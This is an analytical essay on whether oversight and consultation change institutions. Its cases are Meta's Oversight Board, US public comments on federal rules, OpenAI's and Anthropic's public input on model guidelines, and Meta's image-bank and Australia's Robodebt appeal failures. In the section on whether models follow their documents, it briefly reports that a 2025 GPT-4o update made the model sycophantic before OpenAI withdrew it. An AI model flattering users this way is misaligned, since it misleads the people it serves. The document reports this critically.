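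It is still hard to tell from these figures how large the improvement was. The Board asked how many posts about breast cancer Meta had removed over a set period, even if only in Brazil or in Portuguese, but did not get an answer. The changes spared 3,500 posts from automatic removal in those 30 days, which is most of them if the old system would have removed 4,000 such posts, but only 1% if it would have removed 350,000. It is also unclear how many of the 3,500 the reviewers left up. Meta could not count the posts saved since 2021 because its data retention policies had not allowed it to keep the records. In its five-year review, the Board was still urging Meta to do better and cited a later case about breast cancer content.

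The Wampum Belt case produced even less. In 2021 a user posted a picture that referred to the discovery of unmarked graves at a residential school for Indigenous children in British Columbia. Meta's automated systems flagged it as possible hate speech, and a human moderator agreed. The Board found that it was clearly a post against hatred, which Meta's rules allow. It recommended that Meta measure how accurately it handled such posts and whether a reviewer's location affected that accuracy.

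Meta replied that it had no ready sample to test. Its automated systems do not identify posts that break no rule, so specialists would have had to label each one by hand. Thirteen months after the recommendation, Meta gave the Board the precision of its hate speech enforcement overall, which it called "consistently very high". But Meta could remove every post of Indigenous art that it should have left up and still have 99.9% precision, if those posts were its only 1,000 mistakes in a million hate speech removals.

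Shiffman and colleagues conclude that Meta declined to look at a small community because the work would have taken resources from what it considered higher priorities. They still thought the figure met the spirit of the recommendation "at a high level". That assessment is generous, because the figure left the Board's question about Indigenous users unanswered.

Meta has not met other requests for error rates either. After a case about posts on abortion, the Board asked Meta to publish the data it uses to judge how accurately it enforces its rules on threats, and Meta had not done so by the time of the five-year review. In July 2025 Meta said it would study whether it could assess its accuracy on veiled threats every year, and it was still studying this in June 2026. Meta does report that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram worldwide in a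 quarter. But people post hundreds of billions of items in that time, so Meta could have made hundreds of millions of mistakes, and the figure does not show whose posts were affected.

### Arguments over the Board's influence

The Board and Meta cite changes that reach far more people than the rulings do. Since early 2025, users who break certain rules for the first time can avoid a penalty by completing a short educational exercise. Nearly 3 million people began it in three months, and more than 80% of them finished. The Board also pressed Meta to clear delays in cross-check, a system that gives prominent users' posts extra review before removal. Meta then reported that it had cut the time to resolve 90% of those reviews by 96%. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, credits the Board with improving the notices Meta sends to users whose posts it removes after formal government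 reports.

Measurements like these exist for only a few recommendations. In October 2025 Meta listed impact assessments for 12 cases, most based on its internal data. The Board's staff have made some assessments themselves from public posts, including before-and-after counts of an Iranian protest slogan and the Arabic word "shaheed".

The Board had another success in 2023, when Meta followed its recommendation to let users add context to their appeals. In February 2024, Meta received more than 7 million appeals against hate speech removals, and 80% of the users who appealed added context. Yet the European Commission provisionally found that the appeal forms did not allow explanations. Both could be right if users mostly chose from a fixed list of reasons, which would help someone posting satire but might not help the history society.

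The Board's critics accept that it has had some effect. Douek (2024) criticizes the Board in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, but credits it with real independence and meaningful reforms to Meta's moderation. The technology newsletter Platformer was harsher after the Board's first five years, concluding in *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* that "few are satisfied with the result". The Board itself admits to frustrations and says it never gets as much access or influence as it would like.

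Meta's policy changes of January 2025 are the best evidence for the critics. They probably altered more moderation decisions than any of the Board's recommendations has. The company dropped its bans on calling gay people mentally ill and women "household objects or property". It also said it would stop proactively scanning for less severe violations and limit its automated systems to content such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the old approach had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship", but the company gave no error rates, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

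The Board responded in April 2025 with 17 recommendations, including that Meta examine how the new rules might harm LGBTQIA+ people and remove the word "transgenderism" from its hate speech policy. Meta replied in June 2025 that it was assessing whether it could do these two things, and a year later it still listed both as under assessment.

The Board has also made slow progress on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. In May 2026 Meta refused the Board's request for a separate set of rules on AI-generated content. That September the Board ordered Facebook to take down deepfakes of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner, and made nine more recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the video of the councillor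 contained hate speech against refugees, and Meta had decided to leave it up. Meta must follow the orders but can still refuse the recommendations, as it did in May.

On elections, Meta told the Board in June 2025 that it had built the framework the Board had asked for in 2023. The Board welcomed this but had not seen the framework in use. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement on protecting election integrity, prompted by Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account and of elections in Brazil and elsewhere.

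### Who pays for the Board

Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has already committed if it dislikes a ruling. The Board writes in *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* that "Facebook could not fire us for decisions it did not like". However, the trust does not oblige Meta to make new payments.

According to the Board's annual report, Meta contributed $30 million in 2024 to cover the Board's work through 2027, but Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported a commitment of at least $30 million a year for three years. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding sharply that year, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. Its sources also said Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board. The next month Meta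 agreed to fund the Board through 2028 and to keep referring cases, as the Board's co-chair announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. MediaPost, also citing Reuters, puts the new money at $13 million.

The Board therefore depends on Meta for future income and for most of the data on its performance. A high implementation rate makes Meta look responsive and the Board look effective, so neither has much reason to prefer the 34% figure. To its credit, the Board publishes the table that anyone can use to calculate that figure.

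### Whether Meta would have made the changes anyway

Even a verified change counts as an effect of the Board only if Meta would not have made it anyway. Suppose one board recommends 100 things that a company already plans to do, and the company does 75 of them. Another board recommends 100 things that the company had rejected, and the company does 20 of them. The first board has the higher implementation rate, but only the second changed the system. Meta can choose which recommendations to accept, and may well prefer those that are cheap to implement or that match its plans.

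The Board's count includes 47 unproved recommendations, a category defined to cover both changes that Meta says it made and things it says it was already doing. If Meta is right about the second group, the Board did not cause them.

Meta made other changes because the law required them. The Board had recommended that Facebook publish figures on account restrictions, broken down by region and country. In its update for the second half of 2025, Meta marked this recommendation complete and cited the reports it files under the Digital Services Act. EU law requires those reports regardless of the Board's recommendation, and the country figures cover only EU member states.

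The Board's influence is harder to determine for labels on AI-generated content. On 6 February 2024, Meta announced that it would label AI-generated images. The Board had recommended labels only a day earlier, in a case about an altered video of President Biden, so Meta must already have been working on the plan. TikTok and YouTube, which have no such board, introduced labels at around the same time. But in April 2024 Meta extended its plan to more kinds of video, audio and images, and said it was following the Board's advice. The Board may therefore have widened a change that Meta would have made anyway. Users viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook in 29 days of October 2024, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the labelling was due to the Board.

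Shiffman and colleagues acknowledge that linking a change in Meta's published enforcement figures to one recommendation would require controlling for confounders that the Board cannot see. These can be large. In late 2025, for example, a software bug briefly more than doubled the number of posts that Meta removed by mistake. Anyone who compared error rates before and after a recommendation in those weeks would have picked up the effect of the bug.

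The evidence for the Board's influence is stronger where a recommendation was specific and went against a position Meta had just defended. Meta had removed a post with the Iranian protest slogan as a threat, and it reversed its position on the slogan after the Board disagreed. Meta had no obvious other reason to change its treatment of one Persian phrase at that moment. The Board plausibly influenced the repair of the breast cancer classifier too, because it asked for that particular repair and Meta made it within months, although engineers might have found the fault without help.

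The implementation rate can also miss some of the Board's influence. The Board argues that publicity sometimes leads Meta to fix a problem after refusing a recommendation about it, and that the information the Board extracts helps other groups put pressure on the company. Such a fix would be an effect of the Board's work, but the table could still list the recommendation as declined.

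## Public comments and the rules they are meant to change

The Oversight Board has to ask Meta for most of its evidence. Public comments on government rules are easier to study, because the draft, the comments and the final text are usually public. Researchers in the United States have used these records for decades to find out whether commenting on a rule changes it. Some AI companies have also asked the public about the documents that set out how their models should behave. Measuring the effect of those consultations means checking whether the public's comments changed the documents and whether the models follow them.

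### Notice and comment

Most US federal rules go through notice and comment, a procedure that dates from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency publishes a draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone may send written comments, which the agency must consider before it issues the final rule. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) explains that since the 1970s judges have also required agencies to explain why they reject comments that dispute a rule's factual or legal basis. An agency that ignores such comments risks losing the rule in court, so final rules usually open with a long preamble that sorts the comments by issue and answers them.

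Because comments are not votes, an agency can reject a request from a million people if it gives adequate reasons. It can also answer every comment and change nothing, which would make the procedure a ceremonial channel. Shapiro (2013), in *When Will They Listen?*, cites a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) who dismissed the whole process as "Kabuki theater".

To test that charge, researchers usually compare the draft with the final text, list the differences and check which commenters had asked for them.

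### How much drafts change

In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, Leahey measured the differences by breaking rules into single obligations, such as "the operator MUST inspect the equipment". His software split each one into an actor, a verb such as "must" or "may", an action and an object, then looked for the same obligation in the final rule. Across 954 pairs of draft and final rules from 2016 to 2026, only 32% of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. About 13,700 disappeared, and only about 2,050 reappeared in a modified version. The final rules also contained about 6,700 obligations that were not in the drafts. The survival rate varied widely by agency, with about 57% at the Treasury and 19% at the Interior Department.

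Leahey concludes that rulemaking works more like a filter than like line-by-line editing. He did not read the comments, however, so his data show that drafts change a lot but not why. His software compares sentence structure, so it can count an obligation as removed when the agency has only reworded it.

Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, used language models to compare provisions and comments on a much larger scale. Their dataset covers 44 agencies and 42.3 million comments, nearly three quarters of them sent to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In the 6,954 rulemakings for which they had both a draft and a final text, 57% of the draft provisions survived, some with changes. The difference between 32% and 57% is probably due more to how each study identifies a surviving provision than to what agencies did, although the samples differ too. In both studies, agencies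 deleted a provision about six or seven times as often as they modified one.

Spangher and colleagues also matched comments to provisions. Where an agency had modified a provision, it took wording directly from 10.8% of the matched comments and reflected the substance of another 11.8% in its own words. Where it had added a provision, the figures were 26% and 32%. These percentages exclude comments on provisions that the agency kept or deleted, and comments that matched nothing, so they are not shares of all comments. For added provisions, the software also selects comments that resemble the final text, which favours pairs that look like borrowing. Human reviewers who checked a sample without seeing the labels confirmed 80% of the cases that the language model had marked as direct borrowing.

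The agencies' replies in the preambles describe what happened to the text, whatever the reason for it. When an agency said it agreed with a comment, the comment's wording appeared in the rule 74% of the time, compared with 2.6% when the agency said it disagreed.

### Whose requests appear in the final text

The number of people who make a request seems to matter little. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center describes a study of about 1,000 mass comment campaigns, in which an organisation gets supporters to send near-identical letters. The campaigns concerned 21 rules that the EPA proposed between 2012 and 2016. The researchers recorded what commenters wanted and what the EPA did on five points: which parties and substances the rule covered, what outcomes and monitoring it required, and when it took effect. The changes matched the requests 26% of the time for campaigns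 and 42% of the time for comments that companies and organisations wrote themselves.

The EPA's replies would not have revealed this gap. The agency acknowledged 81% of the campaigns and 79% of the other comments, though it referred to the other comments an average of 14 times each, compared with three times for each campaign.

The study does not establish that form letters weaken a case, because the campaigns and the companies wanted different things. Environmental groups ran most of the campaigns and mainly demanded stricter rules, while regulated companies asked for lighter requirements or later deadlines. A later deadline may be easier to grant than a stricter rule. Advocacy groups also often send a detailed legal or scientific comment alongside their campaign, so the study partly compares two tactics used by the same organisations.

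Shapiro studied 12 rules from 2008 to 2010, each with an economic impact of at least $100 million. His research assistants read the preambles and identified 708 issues that commenters had raised. Agencies made a change on 42% of the issues. According to Shapiro's summary of the results, they agreed to 54% of requests to clarify the wording but only 38% of requests to change the substance. Agencies gave their longest replies to legal objections but made the fewest concessions on them, 14%. He suspects that commenters raise legal objections mainly to prepare for a lawsuit, and that agencies reply with the same lawsuit in mind.

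In Shapiro's data, an issue fared no better when several commenters raised it than when one did. But he left out four rules with more than 2,500 comments each because coding them was too much work, so his result doesn't cover the biggest controversies. He also relied on each agency's own summary of commenters' requests. An agency that misdescribed a hard request as an easy one would have looked more responsive than it was.

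The largest study of which commenters get what they want covers the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. In *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker report using a Google language model to read more than 65,000 letters on 417 rules proposed between 1995 and 2024. They matched about 395,000 answers to specific questions that the SEC had asked the public in its drafts, then checked whether each answer agreed with the draft and with what the SEC finally did. Firms agreed with the draft 64% of the time, compared with 39% for retail investors (ordinary people who invest their own money).

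The table gives each group's agreement compared with that of the average letter writer, in percentage points.

| | With the draft | With the outcome, where the SEC adopted the item | With the outcome, where the SEC dropped the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | +7.9 | +1.2 | −8.8 |
| Retail investors | −7.1 | slightly below average | about +7 |

Retail investors seldom got something new into a rule, but they were more often on the winning side when the SEC dropped part of one. The authors suggest this is because rewriting a draft in response to objections is slow and legally risky, while dropping the disputed part is comparatively safe. This would also help explain why agencies delete so much more than they modify.

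### Why a match does not prove influence

Firms agreed with 64% of the SEC's draft positions before the SEC had read any letters about those drafts, so the comments did not produce that agreement. A study that looked only at final rules might easily have credited the comments with it.

Private contact may be one source of firms' agreement with draft rules. Firms that met SEC officials were about 7.2 percentage points more likely to agree with the draft, and meetings accompanied 15% of firms' responses but only about 1% of retail investors'. The meetings may have shaped the drafts, or the SEC may prefer to meet firms that already share its view. Wagner and colleagues followed 125 rules at the EPA, the FCC and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration from the early 1980s to 2009. They found a good deal of influential participation before the comment period opened and after it closed.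 If a company persuades an agency privately and then repeats its request in a letter, researchers who compare the texts will wrongly attribute the change to the letter.

An agency can also anticipate comments. Suppose it wants to give factories 12 months to comply with a new rule. It could propose six months, wait for the industry to ask for 12, and then agree. The final text would match the industry's request, but the comments would have had no effect on the deadline. Shapiro calls this possibility "over-proposing". Conversely, an agency that expects a furious response to a six-month deadline may propose 12 months from the start. The prospect of comments has then changed the rule, but the draft and final text are identical, so the study records no influence.

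Some commenters ask for changes the agency would make anyway. Lobbyists follow agencies closely and have good reason to request things they expect to get, since a win impresses their clients. On a contested issue, someone's request will also match the final text whichever way the agency decides. If half the letters ask for a stricter limit and half for a looser one, any change to the limit will be in the direction that half of them requested.

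The SEC study states that it measured agreement, not the causal effect of letters. Spangher and colleagues go further and conclude that comments "substantially affect the trajectory of regulations". Their data make that plausible, especially where a distinctive phrase appears in a letter and then in a rule, but the data do not show how much matching would occur by chance.

Spangher and colleagues' own project could be used to estimate how often comments match final rules by coincidence. To test whether AI can represent public opinion, they had language models write comments on the drafts in 558 rulemakings. No agency received these comments, so any of their wording that turned up in the final rules would be coincidence. Subtracting the rate of these matches from the rate for real comments would give a better estimate of influence. However, the models may have seen some of the final rules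 in training, which would make coincidence look more common than it is.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology are a good test of the method on AI, because the state requires its agencies to answer each objection or recommendation. The regulations let people opt out of some automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and find out how a business used the technology. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, the California Privacy Protection Agency formally proposed the regulations in November 2024, took comments over the winter and revised them substantially in the spring. Its board voted 5–0 to approve them in July 2025. StateScoop reported the state's final approval, which allowed the regulations to take effect on 1 January 2026.

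The first draft defined artificial intelligence, but the California Privacy Protection Agency later removed the definition. One commenter objected that a company might then claim its software was AI and therefore exempt, and asked the agency to put AI back into the definition of automated decision-making technology. The agency disagreed in its published replies, saying that the definition covers any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions, including technology that uses AI.

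This request can be traced from beginning to end, and it did not change the text. It may still have had an effect, because the agency has now stated in an official document that using AI does not exempt a business, which would make the loophole harder to exploit in a dispute.

A more important change, and one that is harder to explain, narrowed the definition of the technology covered. The November 2024 draft also covered software that substantially helps a person decide, for example by producing a score that the person treats as a key factor. The final definition, as the National Law Review reports it, covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A bank whose staff properly review each loan application with the help of an AI score could therefore be covered by the draft but not by the final rule.

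Business groups had asked for a narrower definition, so someone comparing the texts would count this as a success for them. But Governor Gavin Newsom had also written to the agency in April 2025, warning that the regulations could impose substantial costs, and state legislators had complained that it was exceeding its powers. The agency might have narrowed the definition for any of these reasons. Its replies show which arguments it publicly accepted, but not what it would have done if only the governor had written.

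The final text has also had little chance to change any software, because businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements on it.

### The US AI Action Plan and the EU code of practice

Studies that measure whether public comments changed the 2025 US AI Action Plan or the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are hard to find, and both cases would be difficult to study. The White House asked for ideas in February 2025, received more than 10,000 comments and published the plan in July. It did not publish a draft first, so there is no earlier text to compare. Researchers could check which comments match the plan, but a match alone would not show influence, because the SEC study found matches even in drafts written before the comments.

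The EU code went through three public drafts before the final version of July 2025, so its changes are easy to list. Linking them to requests is difficult because nearly 1,000 participants could send feedback to the experts who drafted the code, and outsiders mostly see only what participants chose to publish. The companies that build the models also had separate workshops with the drafters.

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined three earlier government consultations on AI. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, each from far less than 1% of the population. They asked, among other things, whether each government gave evidence that it had used the feedback, and concluded that officials were "unwilling and unable to create a feedback loop".

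That finding concerns how governments communicate, and a government may use comments without saying so. The American consultation was about whether to restrict AI models whose weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, anyone can download. Anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models, according to Aaronson and Moreno, and in July 2024 the government advised against immediate restrictions. These commenters would count as winners under the SEC study's measure of agreement, but as ignored if the measure were the quality of the dialogue, and neither result shows whether their comments made a difference.

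Analysts' choices about which comments to study also affect whose influence they can detect. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies the evidence that commenters supplied to US agencies on AI. It began with 13,698 comments and excluded 10,452 for being too short, about 80% of which came from individuals. After mass campaigns were also removed, 2,664 comments remained. These exclusions are sensible for a study of evidence, but they mean it cannot show whether ordinary people's short comments had any effect. Agencies also filter comments, and Spangher and colleagues note that at least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse them.

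Some bodies explain their changes voluntarily. The working group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) published a draft, received more than 60 submissions and added a section on how it had used them. The group summarised the feedback without attributing it, to protect commenters' privacy, so readers can see what the group says it changed but cannot check this against the original requests.

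### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

Companies also write rules for AI systems. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, including which instructions take priority and how to handle sensitive subjects. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which accompanied the February 2025 version, OpenAI said that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some of the changes.

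Later that year, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States (*Collective alignment*, 2025). All had to be able to read English. Each participant saw between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained the ranking. Participants did not comment on the Model Spec itself.

OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may somewhat overstate how well the Spec matches the participants' views. As OpenAI acknowledges, the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, so it may have interpreted vague passages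 in line with popular opinion.

Researchers and a second automated process turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, which OpenAI reviewed internally. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises the results. OpenAI agreed to clarify that models may write political content on any topic for a broad or unspecified audience. It declined to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite considerable support among participants, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. Participants also favoured allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed that decision pending more research and product work.

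OpenAI called an amendment a clarification if participants wanted something that the Spec's principles already supported but its wording left unclear, and a change of principle if they wanted something the principles did not support. The political amendment was a clarification, so by OpenAI's own definition the participants had asked for something the company already intended. OpenAI refused or put off the two requests that would have moved it further from its existing position.

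OpenAI may have been right to refuse those requests. It has to consider what happens when a political campaign sends a million tailored messages, while a person ranking answers to one prompt has little reason to think about that. But OpenAI chose which requests to accept, as Meta did with the Oversight Board's recommendations, so saying that it "adopted changes" is weak evidence that the public influenced it. OpenAI also didn't ask the participants whether the final amendments expressed what they had meant.

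In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) reused the survey data in *CoVal* to build scoring guides for 986 prompts. The guides were made from criteria for a good answer, some supplied in the survey and others written by participants, who also rated how much each one mattered to them. The researchers then tested the guides with 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the first survey. When two answers got different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The guides are meant to measure how far a model's behavior is from what people want, so they could help check whether later models come closer. In March 2026, OpenAI said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was still investing in ways to collect public input.

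### Anthropic's publicly written principles

Anthropic had already gone further in 2023 by training a model on principles proposed by the public. Its method, Constitutional AI, has a model criticise and revise its own answers according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the proposals with broad support into a constitution, trained a model on it, and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles.

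*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that the model with the public constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions than the comparison model. The two models did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, and helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, the model with the public constitution tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer.

This experiment has a baseline, which the studies of government rules lack. The model trained on Anthropic's own principles shows roughly what the system would have been like without the public's text, so the difference between the two models is an estimate of the effect of that text as a whole. Because the two constitutions differed in many ways at once, the comparison cannot show which of the public's principles reduced the bias.

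The experiment also measured a research model, and Anthropic decided separately what to change in its products. The known result is modest. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it was using.

### Whether models follow their documents

A new rule in a model's written guidelines affects users only if the model's answers change. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, partly because of how OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings, and the company withdrew the update. The Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy, so amending it would not have prevented the problem.

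Researchers have begun to test systematically how closely models follow such documents. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an audit that uses three language models. One writes prompts to test each statement in a company's specification, the model being audited answers them, and a third judges whether the answers comply.

OpenAI published its own test in March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) used 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Spec, and each prompt had a short guide to what counts as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking graded every answer from one to seven, and only a six or seven counted as compliant.

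| Model | Answers that complied with the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Even the best-scoring model broke the Spec in about one answer in nine. The prompts were everyday requests, not attempts to trick the model, but the authors warn that the mix of prompts does not reflect how often each situation arises in real use. The best-scoring model also did the grading, so it may have favored answers in its own style.

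These scores measure how closely a model's behavior matches a document, so changing either one can change the scores. Guo and Wolfe point out that the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models, which accounts for some of those models' lower scores. A company could likewise raise its compliance rate by rewriting the document to describe what its models already do. If it presented the revision as a response to public comments, it could truthfully report that it had listened and that its models complied, even if no user got a different answer.

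GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* separates evidence about how models behave from evidence about what developers do internally, and finds significant gaps in both. Tracing the public's influence on a model requires both kinds of evidence. Someone would have to establish that OpenAI used the amended clause on political content in training, then give the same political prompts to models from before and after the amendment. The overall scores cannot replace this test. GPT-5 Thinking came out shortly before OpenAI announced the amendment and GPT-5.4 Thinking several months after it, but the two-point difference between their scores covers all 225 parts of the Spec.

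## Successful appeals that left the automated system unchanged

Appeal counts and comparisons of texts seldom show what happened inside an organisation after someone complained. Investigators who can question staff and read internal documents sometimes find out. In two cases, one at Meta and one in the Australian government, they found that people repeatedly won appeals but the system that had made the wrong decisions did not change.

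### A cartoon in Meta's matching bank

In September 2020, during protests in Colombia over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police. It showed three officers beating someone on the ground. Sixteen months later, in January 2022, Meta's software removed the post because the cartoon matched an image in a Media Matching Service bank, a store of images that reviewers have judged to break the rules.

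Meta converts each banked image into a hash, a string of data that works like a fingerprint, and checks posts against it. Meta can use a bank to check only new uploads or to search old posts as well. It can set the software to delete a matching post, cover it with a warning or, if the bank holds harmless images, leave it alone. The cartoon was in a bank for criminal organisations. Meta says two reviewers must agree before an image enters such a bank, but the cartoon was added by mistake, and the software then removed identical copies across the platform.

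According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), 215 users appealed the removal of their posts and 210 won. But the picture stayed in the bank of images that the software used to find matching posts, so the software could go on removing other copies.

Meta had a system for catching this kind of mistake. It raised an alert when users won many appeals over a banked image, and it sent an alert about the cartoon to an engineering team around the time Meta removed the user's post. A month later, when the Board brought the case to Meta's attention, the cartoon was still in the bank. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for re-reviewing it, and Meta did not say when it would otherwise have acted.

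The user whose case led to the repair was one of the five whose appeals failed. Meta had rejected the appeal under a different rule from the one it first cited. The 210 users who won had what they wanted and no reason to go to the Board. Once the Board selected the case, Meta admitted the mistake, reversed all the remaining removals and cancelled the related penalties. Outsiders still don't know how many people lost posts without appealing, because Meta barred the Board from publishing the total.

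The Board recommended that Meta re-examine banked images with high rates of successful appeal, limit how long this takes and publish error rates for its banks. In its reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta accepted the first recommendation in part, promised to work towards time limits for each bank and refused to publish the error rates. It explained that "no single banking team" could apply one solution everywhere. Some teams already pulled out images with many appeals within 48 hours for possible review. Meta expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends a banked image after a few successful appeals until someone has checked it.

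The Oversight Board reports that Meta has since set up an internal team to manage the banks better, which led to a "spike" detection mechanism for finding wrongly banked images sooner. Better detection might not have saved the cartoon, because the earlier alert had worked but nobody acted on it. The circuit breaker is more promising because it stops removals without waiting for a person to act, but it might have come too late for many of the 215 users. The removal of a 16-month-old post suggests that the software was checking old posts against the bank, so it may have taken down many copies before anybody had won an appeal. Without the error rates, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta now corrects its banks faster.

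### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme the Australian government used from 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. Two departments, referred to here as "the department" for simplicity, were responsible for it. The scheme used a fixed calculation rather than a model that learned from data, so the department could have corrected it by changing a rule.

Welfare entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held only the total an employer had reported for a longer period, often a whole financial year. Robodebt's software divided this total evenly among the fortnights, a method known as income averaging. If people did not respond to the department's letter, or could not explain why the tax figure differed from what they had declared, the software treated the average as their real income.

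An invented example with a simplified benefit shows what could go wrong. A student earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. The job then ends, and for the remaining 13 fortnights the student has no income and receives a benefit of $500. Recipients may earn $100 a fortnight without penalty and lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. The student has followed the rules and owes nothing. But the employer reports $26,000 for the year, and the software calculates:

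**averaged income = $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight**

**supposed entitlement = $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50 a fortnight**

**supposed debt = 13 × ($500 − $50) = $5,850**

The scheme also added a 10% penalty, which brings the demand to $6,435.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the method, explains on Austaxpolicy that it works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

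People who disputed a debt had to show their earnings from up to five years earlier, even though the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months, according to the official inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

### Rulings that set no precedent

People could challenge these debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions, and many won. The royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, found that tribunal members made 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the use of averaging to prove a debt, and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances (summarised in Kyrou, 2024, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*). Some of these decisions came after the scheme had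 ended.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. He cancelled only the debt in that case, although his reasoning applied to every debt calculated that way. Decisions at this first level did not bind other members, and the tribunal did not publish them, so the next person to receive such a demand could not find Carney's reasons and cite them. The department did not tell the tribunal about his ruling in later cases, although Kyrou says it had a duty to do so.

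The department could have asked for a second-level review if it thought Carney was wrong, but its lawyers concluded that it had no grounds. A second-level decision would also usually have been public. Internal advice in May 2018 recommended against challenging another ruling because this would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The department accepted its losses in individual cases and kept using averaging, on the basis that some tribunal members still allowed it.

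Nobody in the department took responsibility for working out what the rulings meant for other debts. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that the official in charge of welfare appeals admitted she had never read the key 2017 ruling. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023) says the department's chief lawyer accepted that she had failed to set up a system to monitor the legal issues that tribunal decisions raised. In March 2018 a new head of the department asked about one of Carney's rulings, "Did we make an error?", and the chief lawyer replied that the department had not.

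A separate investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government agencies, ended up protecting the scheme. Officials first withheld 2014 legal advice that averaging was unlawful. They later handed over the advice but falsely assured the Ombudsman that they had changed the process to deal with the problem. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report relied heavily on the department's statement that the scheme was lawful, and the department then cited that report whenever critics questioned the scheme.

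### What ended Robodebt

The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. That month the Federal Court found the practice unlawful in a test case brought by a welfare recipient, Deanna Amato. The government ended the scheme in June 2020, settled a class action later that year and cut the averaged debts to zero.

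Amato's case depended on much the same objection that Carney had accepted 32 months earlier, but the Federal Court gives its judgments in public, and the government has to obey them. A later Australian government agreed in its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* that other institutions should have stopped the scheme long before the court did.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the departments identify important tribunal rulings and bring them to senior officials' attention. It also called for the tribunal's successor to publish first-level welfare decisions with wider legal or policy implications. That successor, the Administrative Review Tribunal, opened in October 2024 and must publish decisions that its president considers legally significant. The president must also tell ministers and agencies about systemic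 problems found in the tribunal's cases. A senior panel can issue guidance decisions, which most members must take into account in similar cases.

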